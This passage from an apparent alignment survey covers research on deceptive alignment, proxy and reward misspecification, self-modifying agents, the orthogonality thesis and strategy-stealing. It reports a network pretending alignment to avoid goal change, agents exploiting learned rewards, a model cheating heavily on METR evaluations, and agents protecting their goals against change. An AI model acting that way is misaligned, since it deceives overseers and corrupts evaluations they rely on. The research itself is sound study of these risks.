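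In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier version of this part of the survey, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the argument seems to assume that every part pursues its goal without limit. An agent could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only ordinary strategies. When Shah writes a blog post, he aims to make it good and rarely thinks about how it serves his overall goals, yet he does not recheck every word. He suggests that an unusual strategy may prompt him to consult his overall goals, or that the subgoal itself may include a time limit.

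Another commenter, nostalgebraist, made a similar point about machine learning systems used at work. One of them can only choose which items to show a user, so not much could go wrong if a far more capable system replaced it, as long as the output stayed the same. David Manheim answered that the underlying difficulty remains, because a part that doesn't know the full objective can do its job badly in ways the designer did not foresee.

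These replies weaken the subsystem argument, though it still shows that a bounded agent rarely has enough computation for every part to consider the whole goal. That alone doesn't make goal-aligned agents worse, because the agent as a whole can keep the designer's objective and use it to decide which subgoals to set and when to drop them. A person who walks to the post office by way of a café does this. The agent does worse only if checking the parts takes a lot of computation, or if it doesn't check them and they pursue their subgoals too far.

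### Whether the smallest program can have its own goal

A program may do a task well only because doing so serves some other goal it has. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suspected that selecting strictly for efficiency would eliminate such programs. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asks whether the smallest *boolean circuit* that solves a problem could be one of them. A boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates, and its size is the number of gates.

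Intuitively, the smallest circuit that predicts well would not contain a part that has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, because a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion and leave out the reasoning. The smaller circuit would also never reach the opposite conclusion. But Christiano saw no easy way to prove this. The reasoning might be so entangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient method could separate them, so a proof could not rely on constructing the smaller circuit. He thought the question mattered little in itself, because realistic training strongly favours simple programs as well as fast ones, but he hoped that answering it would produce useful concepts.

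*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) constructs a possible counterexample from a set of tasks, such as classifying a picture given some labelled examples. It assumes that the smallest circuit that does well enough on all these tasks trains a model on the examples and then runs it, and that on at least one task this model has a harmful goal of its own. Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task that begins with a random choice among them. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average on the separate tasks, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. Under these assumptions, the smallest circuit for the large task runs a harmful model on some inputs.

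The circuit is as small as possible, but the model it finds may be larger than necessary, because nothing requires the circuit to search for the smallest one. Any safety that comes from selecting for efficiency can therefore be lost when the selected circuit itself selects a model.

Commenters objected to the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the finished program, and that a circuit with that program built in should not need to learn anything. Hubinger replied that this is true only for a small number of tasks. Suppose a learning procedure takes a million gates and each stored answer takes a thousand. With more than a thousand tasks, learning takes fewer gates than storing the answers. The comparison would be different if only speed counted, because looking up an answer can be fast even in a table that takes up many gates. A circuit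 might also solve the tasks directly with a set of very good rules, using neither a table nor learning.

One commenter also noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means or on the circuit performing a search, so it would work for any property a circuit might have. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task also has a smallest circuit with the property. Whether such a set of tasks exists is the original question in another form, and the story about learning is a reason to think one does. Hubinger concludes that penalizing running time can't be a complete solution to inner alignment but might be part of one.

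Testing cannot fully replace such a guarantee, even for small programs. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should print only 1s, where printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a long time before printing a 0, and the longest such delay among programs of length $L$ grows faster than any computable function of $L$. So no practical amount of testing can rule out a late failure in every program of a given length, and limiting the program's running time does not solve this. Most short programs may be harmless, but someone who can't read the code would have to rely on that assumption.

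### The cost of pretending

A network might also learn what the base objective is without adopting it as its goal. If it predicts that training will change its goal unless it scores well, it has a reason to score well for now. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. A deceptive network has to reason about its situation as well as the task, so with the same amount of computation, it has less left for the task than a network whose goal is the base objective.

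Pressure for speed can therefore work for or against goal alignment, depending on the alternative. A network that has a simple proxy goal and doesn't model its training may need less computation than a goal-aligned one, while a network that pretends to be aligned needs more. Pressure for a short description may favor the pretending network over the aligned one, because the pretending network can have a very simple goal and work out the base objective from its surroundings, whereas the aligned network has to store that objective.

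Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into separate tasks. The network must first work out that doing well in training will help it achieve its goal. It must then keep checking whether this is still true, which he thinks may be difficult if people monitor it closely. Acting against its developers during training would take further work, which it could avoid by behaving well. Carlsmith illustrates why deception generally takes effort with the example of a murderer, who has to invent a story about that night and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect can just remember what happened.

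Carlsmith is unsure how large these disadvantages are, but roughly estimates the first one. Suppose that a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training. Those ten steps take up 0.1% of its computation. He assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million of a network's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. The share of computation that pretending uses is then a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal avoids using. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

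He calls this calculation "very initial and hazy". A network that can reason about several things in parallel, or remember its earlier conclusions, would have less overhead. But if it stored the conclusion "do well in training", further training might keep that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. This resembles the shortcut Christiano imagined for the smallest circuit.

Carlsmith also compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one for money to spend on something else and the other because they love stacking bricks. He expects the second to be better at it, because that person would develop tastes and habits directly suited to the work. He puts little weight on this argument for AI systems, since human motivation differs from theirs in many ways.

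Carlsmith's two percentages are small, and he warns that other influences, such as when the developers stop training, could easily outweigh them. Developers could make speed decisive by penalizing computation much more heavily. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, which summarizes arguments by Hubinger, this is unlikely to work because the resulting systems would not perform well enough to compete. Carlsmith likewise notes that some ways of putting a network under time pressure come close to using a less capable network. The lost performance would be an alignment tax, but it would come from the method used to select an aligned network, not from the aligned goal itself, which would need less computation than pretending to have it.

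## What happens to a useful proxy as computing power grows

Some proxies help an agent only because the agent is limited. Sorg's swinging arm learned faster with a reward for height, but a stronger learner could have collected that reward forever without finishing the task. A designer who moves such an agent to a faster computer therefore needs to know whether the proxy will still serve the original objective.

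### A state worth passing through but not staying in

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies rewards that conflate *terminal goals*, which a designer wants for their own sake, with *instrumental goals*, which the designer wants only as a means. Its example is a Markov decision process, a set of states with rewards and rules for how actions lead from one state to another. The process has three states, and the agent can move or stay.

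| State | Reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the instrumental state with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental | −1 | Reaches the terminal state | Remains |
| Terminal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The designer wants the highest average reward per step. Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by going to the instrumental state and staying there.

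The instrumental state has a low reward but a high *value*, meaning that it leads to a lot of reward later. Being there instead of in the common state saves an average wait of 100 steps, and each step is worth 0.97 to an agent that always moves, so its value is 97.1 higher. The value of the terminal state is 99.0 higher than that of the common state. Now give the agent a mixture of reward $r$ and value $V$:

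$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

The table sets the value of the common state to 0 and shows what happens as the share of value, $\beta$, increases.

| $\beta$ | Mixed reward per step for always moving | Mixed reward per step for staying in the instrumental state | Designer's reward per step if the agent maximizes the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
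| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |

When $\beta$ passes about 0.0203, the agent switches directly from the best behaviour to the worst. If $M$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, it switches at about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst behaviour if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

They analyse agents that maximize their reward perfectly, but a weaker planner can do well with the same mixture. With $\beta = 0.03$, the mixed rewards of the three states are 0, 1.94 and 99.97. A planner that looks one step ahead moves from the common state to the instrumental state because 1.94 is more than 0, and then to the third state because 99.97 is more than 1.94. With the designer's reward, it would never leave the common state, because the only other state it can reach in one step has a reward of $-1$.

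A planner that looks two steps ahead can compare leaving the instrumental state now with leaving it one step later. Under the mixture, waiting adds 1.94, so the planner stays. At the next step it makes the same comparison and stays again.

| Steps of look-ahead | Designer's reward per step, pursuing the designer's reward | Designer's reward per step, pursuing the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
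| 2 or more | 0.97 | −1 |

A designer who tested both rewards only on the one-step planner would choose the mixture, but it would be the worse choice for a planner that looks two steps ahead.

The failure requires a highly rewarded state that the agent can't visit often, and a state of high value but low reward where it can stay. If the agent had an even chance of leaving the common state at each step, the mixture would have to be more than 58% value before a perfect maximizer got stuck. Reward shaping avoids the problem by rewarding increases in value instead of value itself. The agent then gets a bonus for arriving in the instrumental state but nothing extra for staying there.

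### How people's choices can teach the wrong reward

A designer can mix means and ends by accident. Developers often learn a reward from people's choices between short records of behaviour, and the usual method assumes that people choose the record with more total reward. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she only wants to be healthy.

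Marklund and colleagues model a person who judges each record by its total reward plus the value of its final state. If every comparison shows two possible next steps from the same state, they prove that the usual method learns the values of the states instead of their rewards. Unlimited data would not fix this, because the method's assumption about how people choose is wrong. In the three-state world, the method would learn rewards of 0, 97.1 and 99.0. Staying in the instrumental state would then earn 97.1 per step, compared with 1.9 for always moving. With longer records, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

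In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train agents to play Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from the choices of human therapists might favour these short exercises, so the system could get more reward by repeating them than by curing patients, because cured patients leave. A responsible company would notice and correct this, but the system might then get stuck on another step of the treatment. The theorems cover only the three-state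 world, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards will rarely be exact mixtures of reward and value.

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail by omitting part of what the designer wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models people who care about several attributes of the world and a robot that gradually changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of them. True utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from rising together, and each has a lowest possible level.

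One example in the paper is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system could take the following path.

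| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy and true utility rise together at first. The last 1% increase in the proxy reduces true utility by 12% and leaves the designers worse off than when they started. A system too weak to find this last increase would have served them better.

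Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute a little further and use the resources to raise one that the proxy includes. The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every level of utility, the set of states that reach it with the available resources, ignoring the attributes' minimum levels, must be *compact*, which means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction is then either impossible or bad. If the condition does not hold, the guarantee fails for at least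 one proxy.

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If diversity and well-being stay at 6 in the example, revenue and quality can rise only to 3.7 each, and true utility reaches 19.5. Any gain in the proxy then also raises true utility. This is difficult because the robot has to leave unchanged a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate how much true utility each attribute adds for the resources it uses. At the start of the example, revenue and quality add three times as much as diversity and well-being, so they are the right attributes to include. Once all four have reached 5, the advantage is gone and the designers should stop the system.

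Improvement is guaranteed only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, so a faster robot needs more frequent supervision. When the remedies are combined, people repeatedly choose the attributes that add the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the robot holds all the others fixed. This process approaches the best possible state.

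### A dispute about the condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that proxies can fail in this way but argues that compactness does not explain when they do. Suppose people care equally about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$. Total utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not explain why only the first is harmful.

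Compactness also excludes cases in which proxies fail. It rules out any utility function with a lower limit, because every state, however extreme, then has at least that much utility. If we convert total utility in the example to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, compactness fails, but the world that started at 3 and 3 still gets worse.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best state has some omitted attribute above its lowest level, so maximizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its lowest level and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leads to a worse state than doing nothing would. The world that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, because no world without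 beauty scores more than 4.25, but the world that starts at 2 and 2 does not.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it gives designers something concrete to check, namely how good the world could be with none of a particular thing that their proxy omits. Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy as the best possible utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. In the example, this is about 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.4. Finding and pursuing the true objective is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than that.

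Neth doubts that the remedies would work in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method for choosing a new proxy requires measuring every attribute and true utility, and people usually use a proxy because these are hard to measure. Stopping whenever things get worse is less demanding, since people only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or something else is causing the change. The results concern the long run, so they do not predict how much computing power it takes before a proxy fails.

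### Slightly wrong goals and agents that change themselves

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that a slightly wrong goal causes only a small loss, which seems to contradict the three-state example. Their agent can replace its own way of choosing actions at any time. It gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, discounted by $\gamma$, so its total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. They consider four imperfections in this agent.

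| Imperfection | What is wrong | Can the loss grow through self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimization | The agent's choices are worth up to $\epsilon$ less than the best ones | Yes, exponentially |
| Wrong goal | The agent's utility is off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step | No |
| Wrong beliefs | The agent's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to $\epsilon$ | No |
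| Impatience | The agent discounts the future too heavily | No |

An agent with a wrong goal and no other imperfection loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Errors of $\epsilon$ per step add up to at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may overrate its own plan by this much and underrate the best plan by as much, which gives the factor of 2. If $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100.

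The three-state world is consistent with this bound. Its rewards range from −1 to 100, and a mixture with $\beta = 0.03$ raises the reward of the instrumental state by 2.94, or 2.9% of the range. The bound allows an average loss of about 5.9 per step. The agent loses 1.97 per step, as its average reward falls from 0.97 to −1. This is less than 2% of the range, but it is the most the agent could lose, because no behaviour averages more than 0.97 or less than −1. Tětek and colleagues note that losses should be compared with what the agent can attain, and here the attainable averages are very close together.

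The bound does not usefully limit the loss from incomplete proxies, because their errors are large. In the recommendation example, the proxy can miss 14.1 out of a possible 20 units of utility, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.7 and the bound exceeds the most the agent could lose. If an omitted attribute can fall without limit, the bound does not apply.

Self-modification makes imperfect optimization more dangerous because the agent discounts later losses. Suppose an agent's initial plan is within 0.01 units of the best and $\gamma = 0.99$. A loss 500 steps later counts for only 0.66% of its size, so the plan can include a modification at that step that loses 1.5 units from then on. By about step 920, the agent can lose all 100 units. An agent that optimizes perfectly for a slightly wrong goal avoids this decline, because it never accepts a modification that looks worse by its nearly correct goal.

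These are worst cases for an agent that can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects. The later losses matter little to a designer who discounts the future as heavily as the agent does, but a great deal to one who cares about the distant future and made the agent short-sighted only to save computation. More computing power could reduce this danger by making the agent a better optimizer, even though it makes a badly chosen proxy more harmful.

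### Limiting what the agent can do

Tests of AI systems are also proxies, and capable systems can score well on them in ways the designers did not intend. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It normally counts a trial as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. R&D World reports the results of scoring these trials in three different ways.

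| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The result shows how much a score can depend on behaviour the testers did not want. It concerns a single model, so it is not evidence that cheating increases with computing power. It also does not show what goal the model has, if any.

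*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that almost any fixed proxy that rewards only outcomes becomes dangerous when the agent pursuing it is capable enough. In one example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a far larger blackout. An incompetent agent would be unlikely to get such a change accepted.

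The paper's main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable average reward by the designer's measure. Let $q$ be a number slightly above the average that a capable agent would achieve by maximizing a reward unrelated to people's preferences. Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The information needed is at least

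$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

bits. The factor $1/p$ appears because a proxy that identifies one safe outcome is not much use if the agent can't bring that outcome about. The proxy has to identify many alternatives.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. The paper's figure of millions or billions of terabytes assumes that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. Its practical conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about how good the others are. An extended version relaxes this assumption only within groups of equally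 good outcomes.

The same paper proves that limiting the agent can prevent the harm and still produce some benefit. The limited agent maximizes $\lambda$ times the proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline, such as the behaviour of an untrained system. It stays close to the baseline when $\lambda$ is near zero and pursues the proxy almost without restraint when $\lambda$ is very large. However little information about people's preferences is available, some combination of proxy and $\lambda$ makes the agent do better than the baseline. This requires only that some of the best baseline behaviours can turn out better than others. The theorem does not give the size of the benefit or a way to find the right $\lambda$.

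Developers already use similar limits when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early. These limits also reduce how much good a system can do, so they are an alignment tax. Developers accept this tax because the system's goal is wrong, and an agent that pursued the designer's exact objective would not need the limits. As an alternative, the paper suggests continuing to update the proxy from people's feedback while the agent works, but it leaves open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

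## Whether a fixed goal is a disadvantage among competing minds

The agents described so far mostly had no rivals. When agents compete for resources, one that keeps its designer's objective could lose ground to others whose goals help them grow faster. How likely this is depends partly on whether some goals are harder than others for an intelligent agent to pursue.

### Two forms of the orthogonality thesis

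Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) introduced the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so an agent can be highly intelligent even if its goal strikes people as absurd. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

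Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. For each remaining goal, he imagines a designer with unlimited resources who builds the most effective agent for that goal that could exist in the real world. Anyone who denies the thesis has to claim that, for some goal, this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society would fail even with a million years to work on it.

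The agent that this designer builds might not represent the goal internally. The best reward for Sorg's forgetful bird, for example, gave far more weight to neglected actions than to eating. Armstrong informally defines having a goal in terms of behaviour: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. His argument therefore supports the claim that efficient agents can be outcome-aligned with almost any goal, but it does not show that a bounded agent can be goal-aligned without losing anything.

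Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens paid people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the weak form, there could therefore be an agent that makes paperclips just because it wants them. The strong form adds that this agent does not have to be complicated, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and that wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them.

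The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are. It would also be false if some goals were unusually hard to keep. An agent that improves itself must ensure that its later versions pursue the same goal, and according to Arbital, any special difficulty in doing this would be evidence against the thesis.

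For agents with unlimited computation, researchers can write down formulas that accept any goal. The evidence for bounded agents is weaker. As of early 2017, the latest designs for agents that keep their goals while reasoning about themselves needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. The doubly exponential function $2^{2^n}$ is about 4 billion when $n = 5$ and about $10^{308}$ when $n = 10$, so these designs are far from practical. Yudkowsky argues that critics would have to show why such designs could be efficient for some goals but not others. That is a reasonable demand, but it does not establish that efficient designs exist for every goal.

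In a discussion below the article, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis should count as true if a paperclip maximizer could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, that the maximizer's relative efficiency approach 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even under a 50% standard. He also thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be an exception to the thesis, which would be bad news for alignment. For example, developers might be able to reliably train powerful systems only to pursue goals about their own sensory data.

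*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that even if a combination of intelligence and goal is possible, it doesn't follow that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice. Armstrong's thought experiment concerns only possibility, so we can't predict which minds will compete well without evidence about which combinations are common and require few resources.

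### Goals that shift as thinking improves

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *obliqueness thesis* in 2024. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, that all minds converge on one goal as they become more intelligent. Taylor argues that a bounded mind does not divide cleanly into beliefs that improve with thinking and values that stay the same. Its goals therefore change as it becomes more intelligent, but two such minds can still end up with different goals.

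One argument for this is that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance of a flood. Insurance is worth 100 to her if there is a flood and −10 if there isn't, so its expected value is $0.2 \times 100 - 0.8 \times 10 = 12$. Her neighbour thinks the chance is 50%, and insurance is worth 40 to him if there is a flood and −16 if there isn't, so its expected value is $0.5 \times 40 - 0.5 \times 16 = 12$. Both buy insurance, and they will keep making the same choice if they update their probabilities correctly on the same evidence. An observer cannot tell from their choices alone whether they differ in beliefs or in values. If more thinking can change an agent's starting probabilities, it may also be able to change the agent's values.

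This argument is weaker for an agent whose designer gave it a separate reward function, because the designer can inspect the parts instead of inferring them from behaviour. But a bounded agent also has to guess at mathematical facts it has not had time to prove. *Logical induction* is a theoretical method for making such guesses. Many programs bet on mathematical statements, and the odds change as proofs arrive. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the method is not bound to reach one correct probability for them. It can settle on different ones, much as two agents can have different values. These probabilities are not fixed from the start either, because the method changes them along the way to make them consistent with each other.

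Learning can also replace the concepts in which a goal is expressed. An agent that wants paperclips may come to describe the world in terms of fields and particles, with no clear distinction between a paperclip and other bent wire. It then has to decide what its old goal requires, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for this.

A mind therefore probably could not become much more intelligent without any change in its goal. But trying to keep the goal does not necessarily make the mind less capable. Physicists who know that a table is mostly empty space can still pursue the goal of buying one. The designer's own objective also needs extending when people acquire new concepts, so an aligned agent might have to follow such changes instead of preventing them.

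### The price of being able to switch goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes between being able to build a system for any goal and being able to build one system that can switch between arbitrary goals while running. His argument concerns only systems that can switch.

A system can switch goals easily if its world model, planner and reward function are separate. Its developers replace the reward function, and the planner uses the same model to find a new plan. But planning every decision from scratch takes a lot of computation. Many systems instead learn which actions work well for one reward function and choose actions without planning. These systems are faster, but what they have learned may be useless for a different reward function.

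Suppose a delivery robot works in a city with 1,000 intersections. To reach one depot from anywhere, it needs a table with 1,000 entries that lists the best turn at each intersection. To reach any intersection from any other, it needs about a million entries. It could instead store a map with perhaps 4,000 road connections, but it would have to search for a route on every trip. The robot therefore needs more memory or more time to go anywhere in the city than to reach a single depot.

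Millidge concludes that developers should not expect fully flexible systems by default. Both people and current AI systems fall between complete flexibility and complete specialization. Commenters on *Orthogonality is expensive* replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which systems are possible, and Millidge agreed that he needed a better name for his subject. One commenter added that large models trained on human text already have limited flexibility, because they can pursue most goals a person might plausibly have.

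The memory or computation a system needs does not depend on whose goal it pursues. A robot built only for its owner's depot is goal-aligned and needs only the small table. But developers who expect to make mistakes may want to correct a system's goal later without retraining it. The extra memory or computation this requires would be part of the alignment tax.

### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that draws on Taylor's thesis and on the philosopher Nick Land, makes the stronger claim that minds which improve themselves and compete with each other are unlikely to keep a goal like maximizing paperclips. Its author accepts that intelligence does not lead to human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, but expects competition to favour minds that value intelligence itself, along with a better understanding of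 the world and more options.

According to the essay, a paperclip maximizer has to keep the concept of a paperclip meaningful whenever its understanding of physics changes. It has to go on wanting paperclips after learning that this desire is an accident of its training. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. The author calls the effort of maintaining the goal an "alignment tax" and expects that, in fierce enough competition, agents that make this effort will lose to agents that pursue power more directly. If this is right, the same disadvantage applies to any fixed goal, including the designer's objective.

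The main reply is that agents with very different final goals have reason to acquire the same means. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve for an agent that survives, learns and gains resources. A paperclip maximizer can study electromagnetism without being curious about it, because better science eventually leads to more paperclips. Arbital points out that anyone who expects the maximizer to neglect science is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the maximizer does, but an intelligent enough maximizer would know that way too.

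This reply fails for agents like Sorg's forgetful bird, which did better with a built-in desire to explore because it could not work out for itself how valuable exploring was. Bounded agents can therefore benefit from wanting knowledge for its own sake. However, the essay is about highly capable minds, which are the least likely to need such a desire. An aligned agent could also have a limited desire to explore without valuing intelligence above everything else.

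Agents also have a reason to protect their goals. In an example from Arbital, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and expects that taking it would lead to deaths. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse a change that led to fewer paperclips. Learning where a goal came from does not change this reasoning. People know that natural selection gave them their love for their children, but few see this as a reason to stop loving them.

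Bostrom describes situations in which an agent would change its final goals anyway. If others can inspect its goals, it may gain from making promise-keeping a final goal, because they will then trust it enough to make deals they would otherwise refuse. An agent that cannot change its goals, or cannot let others check them, would miss these deals. An agent may also drop part of a goal that takes too much storage or processing. Suppose that keeping a rarely used part uses 2 units of resources a year and has a one in a thousand chance each year of making a difference worth 500 units. Its expected benefit is 0.5 units a year, so the agent does better without it. In both cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has.

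Even if competition favours some goals, this shows which goals spread, not which goals an intelligent agent can pursue. Selection also acts only on differences in behaviour. An agent that plans to turn its resources into paperclips in a million years can devote them all to growth until then, just like a rival that values growth itself. A goal slows growth when it requires using resources for something else along the way. Most human goals do, because people need food and shelter now. An AI system that serves people therefore has to use resources on needs that can't wait, while a patient paperclip maximizer can postpone making paperclips.

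Competition also may not always favour more intelligence. One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* points to ants, which are very successful because they fit their surroundings closely. If small AI agents could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from each other, huge numbers of fast, simple agents might beat a few very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants do not compete with people for control of the world, and that people could easily change the environment too much for ants to adapt. Thinking also uses energy, so competition should favour intelligence only as long as it gains more resources than it uses.

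The author describes the crux of the dispute as lock-in, the possibility that a system with a simple goal could defeat all its rivals before competition changed that goal. The author answers that such a system would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its successors and prepare for threats it could not foresee. That gives the system a reason to stay intelligent, but not obviously a reason to give up its goal.

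The essay lists observations that would count against its argument, such as capable models that keep their exact training targets through large changes in how they understand the world, or narrow agents that regularly beat agents optimizing for intelligence. It reports no experiments that test either prediction, so its claim about which minds will win remains a conjecture.

### Copying a rival's strategy

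An aligned system would have no disadvantage if it could do everything its rivals do to gain influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines this possibility. Its name comes from a game theory argument that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

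The assumption for AI is that people with aligned systems can copy any strategy an unaligned system could use to gain influence over the long-term future. For example, if people with aligned systems start with 90% of the world's resources and one unaligned system has the other 10%, the people could form nine groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned system. If each group uses the same strategy as that system and does equally well, the groups together should keep about 90%. They can decide later what to use their influence for.

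The assumption can fail in several ways:

- Aligning a system takes computation, data or time, and the rival can spend these on growth. This is the alignment tax.
- Developers may not know how to align systems for every task. If they can align a system that writes software but not one that runs a company, they cannot safely copy a rival that does both.
- People need clean air, food and a working society. An AI system that doesn't need them could use strategies that would kill its human competitors.
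- A rival may be able to persuade people to want different things or to hand over their resources, while people have no similar way to change the rival's goal.
- A rival that cares less about a catastrophe can make threats and take risks that people would avoid.
- People may not try to gain long-term influence, or may entrust their resources to a system that turns out to be unaligned.

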